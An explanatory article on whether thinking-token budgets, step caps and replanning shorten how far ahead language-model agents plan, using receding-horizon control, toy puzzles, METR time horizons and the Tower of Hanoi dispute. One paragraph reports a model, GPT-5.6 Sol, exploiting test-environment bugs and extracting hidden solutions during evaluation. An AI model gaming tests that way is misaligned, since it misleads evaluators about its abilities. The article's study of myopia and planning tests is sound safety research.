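# Reasoning budgets, step caps and replanning as limits on how far ahead language-model agents plan

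## How language-model agents act, and what receding-horizon control is

A language-model agent is a program that passes a task to a large language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or opening a file, and feeds the results back until the model specifies no more actions. Developers cap the amount of text a model may write while it reasons, the depth to which a search program explores alternatives, or the number of actions in a run. Most agents make a new choice after each result. This resembles receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Such a controller doesn't account for anything beyond its last planned step unless its designers build in an estimate of it. The similarity suggests that the limits on language-model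 agents shorten their foresight in the same way, but a language model also has things that a plain controller lacks.

### What a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token in its Claude models is roughly 3.5 English characters. Maher (2025), in *LLMPC*, describes the network as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One run of this function is called a forward pass. A sampling routine then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

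A forward pass can draw on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers set by training. They carry what the model learned from its training text, and they stay fixed while an agent runs. The context is the text the model receives as input, and its maximum size is the context window. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. Claude models have context windows of up to a million tokens, depending on the model. According to Anthropic, everything in a request counts toward the window: the instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions, tool results, and the model's new output, including its reasoning.

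Every forward pass runs through the same fixed stack of layers, so a hard question gets no deeper computation than an easy one unless the model writes down intermediate steps and reads them back as input. The steps it writes before answering are called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is trained to write them routinely. AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026) says that customers of Amazon's cloud service can turn this feature on for several Claude models, but must set a maximum number of thinking tokens when they do. Anthropic notes that thinking is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, though users see its text only if they ask for it.

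### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program, often called a harness, that looks for requests in the model's output and acts on them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If there is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

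Anthropic's developer documentation includes a small example of the same loop. A user asks the model to fix some failing tests. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source file and reruns the tests, which now pass, and on the fourth it reports the fix. The example contains no written plan. Each tool call follows from the request and the observations so far (an observation is whatever an action returns), yet together the calls form a sensible repair. It is hard to tell from the transcript alone how many steps ahead the model was planning on turn one.

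The context connects the turns. Bolin describes stateless requests, meaning that OpenAI's server keeps no record of the conversation and Codex sends the entire history each time. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. It includes the model's earlier tool calls and, in encrypted form, its earlier reasoning items. When the history grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step engineers call compaction.

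### Receding-horizon control

The method is much older than language models. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to optimal control and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s, and the name "model predictive control" to the chemical industry, where engineers used it to run plants. A truck makes an easier example than a refinery. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, built a controller for a heavy truck on a simulated highway. The state consists of the truck's position, lane and speed, a counter that spaces out lane changes, and the states of the vehicles nearby. An action is an acceleration together with a command to move one lane left, move one lane right or stay. At each time step *t* a receding-horizon controller does the following:

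1. It measures the current state.
2. It searches for the sequence of *N* actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next *N* steps.
3. It applies the first action of that sequence and drops the rest.
4. It measures the new state at *t* + 1 and solves the problem again, with the window moved forward by one step.

The second step in symbols, leaving out refinements, is:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(\hat{x}_i, a_i) + V_f(\hat{x}_N), \qquad \hat{x}_0 = x_t, \quad \hat{x}_{i+1} = f(\hat{x}_i, a_i)$$

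Here $x_t$ is the state the controller has just measured, $\hat{x}_i$ is the state it predicts for *i* steps later, and $a_i$ is the action it would take there. The function *f* is the prediction model. The stage cost ℓ assigns a penalty to each step, for instance for driving too slowly. The terminal cost $V_f$ estimates the total cost after step *N*. Hamze and colleagues keep this basic structure but add a discount on later steps, an average over uncertain traffic, and a rule that excludes plans with too high a risk of collision.

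Replanning at every step corrects for bad predictions, because each new plan starts from the measured state rather than the predicted one. It does not lengthen the window. Suppose that pulling out to overtake a slow vehicle adds 2 units of cost immediately and saves 1 unit in every step from the fourth onward. A controller with *N* = 3 and no terminal cost counts the added cost but none of the saving, so the truck stays where it is. The problem looks the same one step later, so the truck may follow the slow vehicle for an hour even though it replans at every step. With *N* = 6, the window includes 3 units of saving and the truck pulls out. A terminal cost that added more than 2 units for ending the window behind a slow vehicle would have the same effect at *N* = 3.

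Game-playing programs share this design. Bertsekas compares it with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which searches a limited number of moves ahead and then uses a pretrained neural network to score the position at the end of the search. He calls the two architectures very similar. Language-model agents resemble them less closely.

### The two side by side

The correspondence that makes the comparison tempting runs like this:

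| Receding-horizon controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Measured state | The context: the task, the earlier actions, the latest observation |
| Prediction model *f* | What the weights carry about how files, programs and people behave, sometimes spelled out in the chain of thought |
| Window of *N* steps | However many future actions the chain of thought works through |
| Cost ℓ | The task as the prompt words it, together with whatever preferences training has left in the weights |
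| Apply the first action, measure, solve again | Execute a tool call, append the result, query the model again |

Maher explicitly matches language-model planning to receding-horizon control. In his version, the harness writes the current state into a prompt, the model generates tokens, and a simple mapping turns them into a plan of actions covering *H* steps, where *H* is the length of the planning window. He claims that this plan approximates the one an exact controller would compute, and that a language model producing plans therefore in effect roughly minimises a cost function. In LLMPC, the method he builds on this view, the model proposes several plans. A program simulates each plan, a cost function ranks them, and the harness carries out up to *H* steps of the best one before asking for new plans.

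Maher tested the claim on a weight attached to a spring, which the controller must push to a target position and bring to rest. The window was three steps, and the harness executed two of every three before replanning. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, proposed the plans, and conventional optimisation software solved the same problem exactly for comparison. When the model proposed a single plan, the cost averaged 8.21 times that of the exact solution. With 15 proposals to choose from, the ratio fell to 1.30. The model was poor at minimising the cost on its own but did quite well when its proposals were ranked, and much of the improvement came from a cost function outside the model. Maher's prompt also supplied everything that makes this a control problem, namely the equations of motion, the goal and the length of the window.

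The analogy is weaker still in his other tests. On a set of trip-planning puzzles, GPT-4o produced a valid itinerary in 14.5% of cases on a single attempt and in 44.6% when it could revise its proposal over seven rounds, with a checker listing the constraints it had broken. The model is correcting a draft between rounds, whereas a receding-horizon controller acts on the world and then measures what has changed. Maher wrote in 2025 that the connection between the two fields was largely unexplored, but *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) had already applied predictive control to the choice of the next tokens, in a method called Predictive-Decoding.

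An ordinary coding or web agent is much less like a controller than Maher's spring experiment is. For one thing, it usually has no explicit cost. The prompt states the goal in a sentence, and no part of the program adds up the costs of future steps and picks the plan with the lowest total. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, where they built an agent modelled on predictive control. They write that language environments provide "neither explicit dynamics nor costs", so they added both. In their design, one component proposes a few candidate actions, a language model predicts the observation that each would bring, and an evaluator, also a language model, gives each a cost between 0 and 100 for expected progress and risk. A final component takes these scores into account when it chooses or composes the action.

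Lu and colleagues predict only one step ahead to limit computation, so their result is a useful test of how much the window matters. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which a run may last 30 actions, their agent completed 65.7% of the tasks on a single try using a Gemma 4 model from Google. ReAct, an agent loop in which the model reasons before each step but proposes only one action, completed 20.1%. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on ScienceWorld, a game of simple experiments, ReAct came out slightly ahead, at 34.4% to 32.2%. Some unknown part of the gain on ALFWorld comes from the agent's memory of past successes and failures, but predicting only one step ahead evidently did not prevent it from finishing much longer tasks. One plausible reason is that a score for progress towards the goal already includes a guess about the remaining steps, which makes it more like a terminal cost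 than a stage cost.

An agent's planning window also has no fixed length. An engineer chooses a controller's *N*, but an agent's chain of thought may consider only the next command on one turn and sketch the whole job, down to the final test run, on the next. A limit on thinking tokens does not fix *N* either, because the same hundred tokens can describe one edit in detail or list twenty edits in outline.

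Agents differ most from plain controllers in memory. A plain controller applies the first action of its plan and discards the rest, as Bertsekas explains, and its next decision depends on the newly measured state. An agent's earlier text stays in its context. Codex even has a tool for writing and updating a task plan, which, like any other tool call, becomes part of the input for later turns. The fourth step of the controller's cycle therefore has only a partial counterpart in the agent. The harness queries the model again after every observation, but the model's earlier plans are still in its input, and it can continue to follow them.

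AI safety researchers are interested in the question because of myopia, which in this field means short-sighted planning. In the extreme case, an agent counts only immediate rewards. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where safety researchers publish and argue, suggests that such an agent might lack instrumental incentives, that is, reasons to seek things like long-term influence as a means to later ends. A cap looks like an easy way to get a myopic agent, since a developer can set it by changing a single number, without retraining the model.

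## What it can mean to plan far ahead

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to move her website to a new server and keep it running through the December sale, two months away. The agent writes its next four commands, runs one, reads the output and plans again. Its harness stops it after 60 commands. Someone could fairly say this agent plans four commands ahead, 60 commands ahead or two months ahead, and a cap on one of these doesn't necessarily limit the others.

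### Six quantities

| Quantity | Definition | In the website example |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead depth | The number of future steps an agent works out explicitly before it acts | Four commands |
| Commitment length | The number of actions the agent carries out before it reconsiders its plan | One command |
| Run length | The number of actions or tokens the agent may use before the harness stops it | 60 commands |
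| Objective horizon | How far ahead outcomes count in what training or instructions direct the agent to achieve | Two months, up to the end of the sale |
| Effective horizon | The longest delay at which a consequence, if the agent learns that it has changed, alters what the agent does now | Between three weeks and a year: the agent acts now on news that a security certificate runs out in three weeks, but not on news that the hosting contract ends in a year |
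| Reach | How far ahead lie the outcomes that the agent's behaviour reliably brings about, whether or not it worked them out | Six months: the sites it moves stay up for about that long, until old log files fill the disk |

The word "explicitly" in the definition of lookahead depth means that the future step appears outside the network's activations, as a line in the chain of thought or a position in a search program's tree. A model that anticipated step five only within its activations would have a longer effective horizon but no greater lookahead depth.

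Lookahead depth and commitment length are easy to confuse because a controller's designer chooses both. In Maher's spring experiment, the lookahead depth was three and the commitment length was two. The truck controller has a commitment length of one, which didn't let it plan past the end of its window.

Run length is also different from lookahead depth. The household agent of Lu and colleagues had a run length of 30 actions but a lookahead depth of one. Run length doesn't limit how long an agent's effects last either, because a single command can schedule a nightly backup that continues for years after the agent has stopped.

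The objective horizon is set by the task or the training, and an agent's reasoning may fall well short of it. A chess program rewarded only for winning has an objective horizon of a whole game, even if it searches only four moves deep. Reasoning can also extend past the objective horizon. Basic language-model training scores the prediction of one token at a time, but a model choosing between "a" and "an" will do better if it has some idea of the noun that follows.

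Lookahead depth, commitment length and run length are measured in steps or tokens, but the shop owner cares about weeks. Sixty commands might take ten minutes, and there is no general rate for converting commands into weeks.

### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two doors and may open one. Door A pays 1 immediately. Door B pays nothing for four steps and then 10 on the fifth. A planner with lookahead depth *N* adds up the payoffs over the next *N* steps and opens the door with the larger sum:

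$$S_N(A) = 1, \qquad S_N(B) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } N \le 4 \\ 10 & \text{if } N \ge 5 \end{cases}$$

With *N* = 3 the sums are 1 and 0, so the planner opens door A. With *N* = 5 they are 1 and 10, so it opens door B. The 3-step planner leaves the 10 out of its sum entirely rather than undervaluing it, so even a prize of a million on the fifth step wouldn't change its choice.

A planner with a lookahead depth of only 1 can also choose door B if it has an estimate *V* of what each door leads to after the first step. It compares 1 + *V*(A) with 0 + *V*(B). If *V*(A) is 0 and *V*(B) is 10, it opens door B, just as the 5-step planner does. The estimate can be far off, because when *V*(A) is 0, any *V*(B) above 1 gives the same choice. The terminal cost in receding-horizon control plays the same role as *V*, but it measures penalties instead of payoffs.

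The estimate might come from a sign on the door, a designer or training on thousands of earlier doors. The planner does the same arithmetic in every case, but the source matters when the world changes. Suppose someone removes the prize behind door B. A 5-step planner whose prediction model includes this news compares 1 with 0 and opens door A. The 1-step planner switches to door A only if the news also changes *V*(B). If *V*(B) stays at 10, it opens door B and gets nothing.

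### A corridor with a wall

An agent starts in a corridor whose squares are numbered by their distance from the goal, from 100 at the start down to 0 at the goal. A display shows it the numbers of the neighbouring squares, and at each step it moves to the lowest. It never considers more than its next move, so its lookahead depth is 1. It still gets to the goal every time, which gives it a reach of 100 steps. An observer who saw only the path could easily credit it with a 100-step plan.

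Then someone builds a wall across the corridor just past square 40. The way round is through an opening three squares back, at square 43, which leads sideways into a parallel passage that runs on to the goal. The display counts squares as if the wall weren't there, so it shows 40 at the wall. The detour takes the agent back to 43, sideways to 44, and then forward again, so the number first drops below 40 on the ninth step. If the agent looks only one step ahead, every move raises the number, so it stays at the wall. To get out by searching, it would have to look nine steps ahead and compare the numbers at the end.

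A display that showed the true walking distance, including the detour, would also solve the problem, because the same one-step agent would then turn off at square 43 and never visit the wall. How far ahead an agent needs to look therefore depends on how good its estimates are and how often the task requires things to get worse before they get better. Programmers face this kind of problem when they reorganise software and must break many of its tests before all of them can pass again.

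### Other uses of "effective horizon"

In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error on rewards, "effective horizon" has other meanings. Many researchers in the field discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), and "effective horizon" often refers to this sum.

For γ = 0.6 the sum is 2.5 steps, but an agent with this discount still opens door B, because 10 × 0.6⁴ is about 1.3, which is more than the 1 behind door A. A prize of 100 would be worth waiting for even if it came on the tenth step. So 1/(1−γ) describes how quickly rewards fade, not a distance beyond which they stop counting. In the sense used in the table above, this agent's effective horizon grows with the size of the reward. A planner that stops adding after three steps ignores any later reward, however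 large.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define the effective horizon as a property of a task. They base it on a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of *k* actions, continues at random *m* times from the end of each sequence, and averages the rewards. The effective horizon combines *k* and *m* into one number, which is roughly how many steps ahead a planner must search to identify the best next action if it uses random play to estimate the rewards after those steps.

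In a harder version of door B, four forks lie behind the door, each with two branches, and only one route leads to the prize. An agent that opens door B and then moves at random finds the prize once in 16 attempts. Its average payoff is 0.625, so an agent searching one step deep (*k* = 1) prefers door A. With *k* = 2, the search also covers the first fork. Random play from the correct branch succeeds once in eight attempts, which raises the average payoff to 1.25, so the agent prefers door B. Two steps of search are therefore enough to choose a prize five steps away, as long as the agent runs enough random trials to estimate the average payoff accurately.

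Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 environments drawn from Atari games, procedurally generated games and simple grid worlds, with time limits between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of them, about two-thirds, an agent can act optimally without deeper search by always taking the action that would score best if every later action were random. PPO, a popular training algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

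These are deterministic games, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the proportion could be very different for office work or software. Still, the result makes the open corridor seem less contrived, because in many games, playing randomly to the end gives enough information about distant rewards to choose the first move without planning.

### Two tests

Researchers can see an agent's lookahead depth in a search tree and partly in a chain of thought. They have to infer its reach and effective horizon from behaviour, and the two examples suggest a different test for each.

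The performance test measures how often an agent reaches a good outcome *d* steps away when a tempting choice leads elsewhere. A researcher can estimate the agent's reach by raising *d* until the agent starts to fail. The one-step agent passes at *d* = 100 in the open corridor but fails at the wall, so the estimate depends on which tasks the researcher includes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs a well-known test of language-model agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do many of them and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

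A long time horizon is evidence of an agent's reach, measured in human labour, but it doesn't show how far ahead the agent looks. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent might get through much of such a task by repairing whatever is broken now, as the one-step agent gets through the open corridor. METR also rejects the reading that a time horizon is how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

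Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He cites The Information for the figure and notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

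An agent can also pass a performance test by a route the researcher didn't intend, such as copying the answer, which isn't evidence of foresight. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of these values reliable.

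The sensitivity test is more direct. A researcher puts the agent in the same situation twice and changes only what it learns about a consequence *d* steps away. If its present action changes, its effective horizon is at least *d*. A language model's output varies from one sample to the next, so the researcher needs many samples of each version and compares how often each action occurs. In symbols, the test looks for a difference between

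$$\pi(a \mid c, r_d = 10) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid c, r_d = 0)$$

where π is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, *c* is everything else in its context, and $r_d$ is the payoff that it expects on step *d*. The change should be large enough to reverse the best choice. If the prize behind door B falls from 10 to 9, a perfectly far-sighted agent still opens door B.

Four agents at the doors produce three patterns:

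| Agent | When door B pays 10 | When it learns that door B pays 0 | Performance test | Sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-step planner with no estimate | Opens A | Opens A | Fails | Fails |
| 5-step planner | Opens B | Opens A | Passes | Passes |
| 1-step planner whose estimate follows the news | Opens B | Opens A | Passes | Passes |
| Agent with a fixed habit of opening B | Opens B | Opens B | Passes | Fails |

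The habit could come from training on thousands of rounds in which door B always gave a reward of 10. In that case, training has fitted the agent's behaviour to a distant reward that the agent no longer takes into account. A coding agent might have the same kind of habit if it writes tests after every edit, even when the user says she will throw the program away in an hour. The tests would normally save trouble weeks later, so the agent's reach is long, but what it learns about those weeks doesn't affect what it does.

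An agent can also pass the sensitivity test and fail the performance test. It may open door B because it has learned of the prize, then turn back on the third step. The prize influenced its choice, but the agent doesn't reliably reach the prize.

The wording of the news affects what the agent has to work out. "Door B is now worthless" practically gives the agent the value *V*(B), while "the chest in the fifth room is empty" leaves it to connect the chest with the door. An agent that responds only to the direct wording can use an estimate but may be unable to work one out. An agent might also produce a false positive by avoiding door B merely because the word "empty" appears near its name. One check is to add a sentence that contains the same word but changes nothing, such as "the chest behind door B was empty last year and holds 10 today". If the agent still avoids door B, it is probably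 reacting to the word.

### From a cap to short foresight

The case for thinking that a cap makes an agent short-sighted has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The cap limits how many future steps the agent works out before it acts.
2. Later consequences influence the action only through such working out.
3. Nothing carried over from earlier steps adds foresight.
4. Therefore, consequences beyond the cap do not influence the action.

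All of this is true by construction for the 3-step planner at the doors, which has no estimate of what comes after the third step and keeps no notes. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it for language-model agents has to reject at least one premise.

The argument needs the third premise, even though it can look redundant. Suppose the 3-step planner has a notebook and may wait a turn before it chooses a door. On the first turn it works out the first three steps behind each door and writes down where they lead. On the second turn it starts from its notes and works out the next three. It now knows about the prize on the fifth step, although it never worked out more than three steps in a single turn.

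The conclusion is only about the effective horizon. It could hold for an agent that still has a long reach, because a habit that training has fitted to distant outcomes keeps producing those outcomes. Showing that a capped agent finishes long tasks is therefore not enough to refute the conclusion. Refuting it requires a sensitivity test or something close to one.

The premise that a cap limits how much of the future an agent works out is false if the agent spells out just as much under a tight cap as under a loose one. A researcher could test this by counting the future actions in the chain of thought at limits of, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. If the agent lists twenty actions every time and only describes them more briefly at the lowest limit, the cap isn't limiting its lookahead depth. The same is true if the agent spends all its extra tokens rereading the task. For a search program,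 the premise is nearly true by definition, because the cap is itself a number of steps. Even then, one step could be "deploy the site", which might stand for fifty commands.

A researcher could test the premise that later consequences matter only if the agent explicitly works them out by turning written reasoning off, or limiting it to three steps, and then changing a consequence at the fifth. If the agent's action changes, the consequence must have influenced it in some other way. The agent may be using a learned estimate that plays the role of *V*(B), or it may be doing hidden planning, in which the network works out future steps in its activations without writing them down. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these two possibilities. The researcher would have to find activity in the network that represents a future step, alter it, and check whether the present action changes accordingly.

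Testing whether anything carried over adds foresight requires comparing two copies of an agent with the same cap and the same latest observation, one with its earlier notes and one without. If only the copy with notes responds to a change on the fifth step, the notes have extended its foresight. But notes also hold plain facts, such as a file name, and an agent without them may do worse for reasons unrelated to planning. A cleaner experiment would keep the facts and replace only the plan, for instance with one that leads through door A, and see which door the agent opens.

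A cap may well reduce the influence of later steps without eliminating it. The conclusion as stated requires that steps beyond the cap have no influence on the agent, so it would be false if an agent under a 3-step cap responded to the fifth step half as often as it did without the cap. The cap would still have helped a developer who wanted a more short-sighted agent, although whether short foresight makes an agent safer is a separate question.

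## Limits on thinking tokens

A thinking budget is a limit or target for the number of tokens a model uses to reason before it answers or acts. Some budgets are hard limits, which a program enforces by cutting the model off. Others are targets, and the model may use more tokens or fewer. Both kinds limit or target tokens rather than future steps, so they shorten an agent's lookahead only if looking further ahead takes more tokens.

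### How the limits work

The crudest limit is an output cap. The program that runs the model stops it after a fixed number of tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. Reasoning and answer usually share the cap, so a long chain of thought can leave no room for the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The model got 0.08% of them right with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024, with all other settings unchanged. In a separate run with thinking turned on and a cap of 256, the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never reached an answer.

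*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a way to shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts this marker once the model reaches the limit, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives the best answer it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop, but after "Wait" it reread the question and counted three.

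On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition, s1-32B scored 50% (15 problems) without budget forcing and 57% (17 problems) when "Wait" was added to make it think longer. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most or all of the link between length and accuracy in this method to cutting the model's thinking short. Adding "Wait" had uneven effects, raising accuracy the fourth time and lowering it the fifth.

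A developer can also ask for a certain length of reasoning in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with prompts that gave the model a maximum number of tokens, a maximum number of steps, or a general instruction to think for a short or a long time. A "step" in these prompts meant about 100 tokens of reasoning, so the step limit didn't limit future actions.

Verma tested whether two Qwen models keep to a requested length, again on GSM8K:

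| Thinking tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 479 | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 | 89.3% | 96.7% |

Both models exceeded the lowest requested length and fell well short of the highest. Their reasoning got longer as the requested length increased, but quadrupling the request added only 70% to the smaller model's reasoning and 42% to the larger one's. Accuracy hardly changed. The test covered only easy problems and two models from one family, so a web agent with a harder task might respond differently. Verma recommends a cap or a forced end to the reasoning for anyone who needs a firm limit.

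Anthropic's fixed budget is a number of thinking tokens, at least 1,024, that the developer sets and that Anthropic's documentation describes as "a target rather than a strict cap". The model may stop thinking well before reaching it. The hard ceiling is a separate setting, max_tokens, which normally covers the thinking and the answer together. Anthropic also includes the budget in the model's prompt.

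Anthropic has deprecated fixed thinking budgets. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept them, but models from Claude 4.7 on reject any request that contains one. These newer models use adaptive thinking instead, in which the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Developers can influence this by setting an effort level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists five levels, from "low", at which the model skips thinking on simple tasks, to "max", at which it always thinks and has no constraint on "thinking depth". At the default level, "high", it almost always thinks. Thinking depth means how thoroughly the model reasons, and it has no fixed relation to how many steps ahead the model plans.

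Anthropic calls effort "soft guidance". A harness can add to it with a sentence in a single message, such as a request to think hard on a planning step. The model can also think between tool calls, so the amount of written planning can vary from turn to turn under the same settings. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b also has effort levels. Verma worked with it but left it out of the length test because the software couldn't count its reasoning tokens directly.

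### From tokens to steps

Suppose an agent has three options at every step and needs 50 tokens to describe and assess each one. If it writes out every possible sequence of *d* steps, it has 3 options to assess at the first step, 9 at the second, 27 at the third and so on. The total cost in tokens is

$$50\,(3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^d) = 75\,(3^d - 1)$$

Looking four steps ahead takes 6,000 tokens, five steps takes 18,150 and six takes 54,600. Each further step roughly triples the tokens needed, so cutting the budget from 54,600 to 18,150 removes two-thirds of the reasoning but only one step of lookahead.

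An agent that follows a single line of play considers only one option per step, so it can plan 320 steps ahead with 16,000 tokens. If it explores the full tree, the same budget covers only four steps. An agent can also keep just the two most promising lines at each step. It then assesses three options at the first step and six at every later one, which lets it plan 53 steps ahead with the same budget.

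These agents have the same budget but very different lookahead depths. How far ahead each one plans depends on how many alternatives it can safely ignore, and therefore on how good its guesses are. In the corridor with the wall, an agent that already suspects the opening is at square 43 needs to write out only one route of nine steps. An agent with no idea where the opening is may have to write out many routes. Training is one source of such guesses, so a cap that severely limits one model's planning may barely affect another's.

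A plan can also be much shorter than the actions it describes. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. This program prints every one of them:

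```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "->", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)

move(20, "A", "B", "C")
```

To get 20 disks from A to C, the program moves the top 19 to B, moves the largest to C, and then moves the 19 from B to C. It moves each smaller stack the same way, down to a single disk. At 10 tokens a move, listing every move would take about 10.5 million tokens, while writing the program takes roughly a hundred.

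When an agent writes this program, move 700,000 doesn't appear anywhere until the program runs, so it adds nothing to the agent's lookahead depth. But if the agent passes the program to its harness in a single tool call, the agent's commitment length is over a million moves.

A compact description can still give the agent foresight, though. The largest disk moves only once, on move 524,288, because moving the other 19 disks out of its way takes 524,287 moves. An agent that learns it must stop after 500,000 moves can therefore work out in a line or two that the largest disk won't have left its peg, and decline the task. It can do this with a token budget too small to list the first hundred moves.

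### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the same puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models break down long before they run out of tokens. They tested several models on gradually larger versions of each puzzle, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all now several generations old. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a solution didn't have to be the shortest one to count.

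Each model did well on small puzzles, did worse on larger ones, and solved almost none past a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves, and the models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, even though most of their budget was unused. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same size.

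Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen mainly argues that the test counted models' unwillingness or inability to type out long lists as a failure of reasoning. At about 10 tokens a move, the list for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. In a replication on Twitter, one response broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them.

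Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

The reply also has problems, several of which Lawsen admits. There were too few trials for a reliable success rate, and an earlier version got the token calculation wrong. The most serious problem is that the models fail before nine disks, even though the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models stop early because they misestimate how many tokens they have left. That may explain responses that trail off with an apology, but not a wrong move in the middle of a list.

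Later tests also suggest that the token limit is not the main cause of failure. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no response reached that limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model work through the puzzle in stages, so that no single response had to contain the whole list of moves. The model still failed on the harder puzzles. Its token use per request rose with difficulty on the puzzles it could manage and fell on those it couldn't, much as in the Apple experiment.

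Small errors that add up are a more ordinary explanation, but they can't be the full explanation either. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99.9%, and the errors are independent, it completes a list of 2,550 tokens without a mistake only about 8% of the time. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks and then went wrong before move 50 with 12, which we wouldn't expect if the error rate were constant.

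Lawsen is clearly right about the impossible river crossings. The Lua result shows that the models had a correct solution available, but not that they planned it, because the Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise that a model can probably write from memory. The token limit also explains little about why the models fail at eight or nine disks.

The token cap doesn't determine the number of steps in a plan, whether Shojaee and colleagues or Lawsen is right. If Shojaee and colleagues are right, the models' written lookahead fails at a few hundred moves or fewer, with most of the budget unspent. If Lawsen is right, a model can specify 32,767 moves in less than a tenth of the budget.

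### What budgets change in practice

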